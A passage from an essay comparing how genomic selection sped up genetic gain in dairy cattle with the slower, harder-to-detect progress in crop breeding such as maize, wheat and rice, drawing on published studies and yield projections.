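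*The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compares French bulls from before and after the change and shows what breeders gave up in return. The last column gives the gain per generation, which is the yearly gain multiplied by the generation interval.

| Breed | Generation interval | Yearly gain | Gain per generation, compared with before |
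|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 times shorter | 50% higher | 0.88 |
| Normande | 1.9 times shorter | 71% higher | 0.90 |
| Holstein | 2 times shorter | 33% higher | 0.67 |

Each generation brought less improvement, probably in part because predictions for young bulls are less accurate than results from many daughters. But generations were shorter, so improvement per year rose, as expected from the breeder's equation when accuracy falls by a smaller percentage than cycle length.

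Crop breeders cannot easily copy this success. Dairy farmers in many Western countries have recorded milk yields since the late 19th century, and breeders were already combining those records in national databases to predict the value of young animals. By April 2021, Germany's prediction model for milk drew on 43,699 bulls and 249,363 cows. Gholami and colleagues explain that plant breeders usually looked only at the latest trials from their own programme. Each programme also bred for its own region, which made it harder to combine data.

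Dairy breeders also get new data without running special trials, because farms still keep milk records. Cole (2025), in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, stresses that predictions still depend on these records. A wheat breeder who skips a yield trial, by contrast, loses that trial's data.

The greatest difference is in what breeders sell. A dairy company can sell semen from a chosen bull as soon as he is old enough to produce it, so a shorter generation interval quickly helps farmers. A wheat breeder who has chosen a promising seedling must still fix a line, test it and multiply its seed. Even in cattle, Cole reports that generation intervals are close to the biological minimum and will probably not fall further unless breeders can produce new generations from embryo cells in a laboratory.

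### Why crop gains have not clearly accelerated

The dairy results support the view that slow testing held breeders back, since gain rose sharply once they stopped waiting for daughters. Most earlier improvements in crop breeding did not remove the equivalent wait. Computers and larger programmes helped breeders compare more plants, but breeders usually still waited for yield trials before choosing parents. As late as 2021, Gholami and colleagues listed only two CGIAR crops, cassava and maize, in which breeders were using genomic selection to shorten the cycle.

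Winter nurseries and Borlaug's shuttle breeding don't fit this explanation well, because they did save time, although breeders still had to test the lines afterwards. Some programmes have made faster gains by concentrating on repeated crossing. Cobb and colleagues cite Brazilian rice programmes that crossed the best plants within a closed population and gained 2.0% and 3.6% a year over three cycles. Public programmes for small farmers in poorer countries typically gained well under 1% a year, and that rate has not apparently improved in 30 years.

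The increasing difficulty of breeding probably also explains part of the record. Breeders must replace resistance genes that fail, and sorghum may be near a limit set by water. But dairy breeders doubled their gain after a century of organised selection, which they would not have done if ideas had run out. In maize, testing more candidates brings diminishing returns, and this could account for much of what Bloom and colleagues measured, without any shortage of useful genes.

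Clancy points out that total American spending on farm research stagnated in the late 20th century. With a lag of about 20 years, productivity growth would have slowed from around 2000. Stalled funding could therefore explain slow progress in farming as a whole, and perhaps in sorghum, but it is a poor explanation for maize breeding, where research effort rose 23-fold.

It is also too early to judge genomic selection in crops by farm yields. The German seed company KWS began researching it around 2008 and used it routinely a few years later. If American maize companies adopted it in about 2012 and needed seven years to release a hybrid, the first hybrids bred with it would have reached farmers in about 2019, just after the Nebraska data end.

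Suppose genomic selection then doubled genetic gain in maize from 80 to 160 kilograms per hectare a year. By 2022, new hybrids would be only 240 kilograms per hectare ahead of the old trend, which is less than the typical error in estimating one variety's yield from a year of German maize trials at ten sites. By 2029 they would be 800 kilograms ahead, and side-by-side trials at many sites would almost certainly detect the difference. Any further gain from the AI tools that breeders have adopted since 2024 would take until the mid-2030s to show up as clearly.
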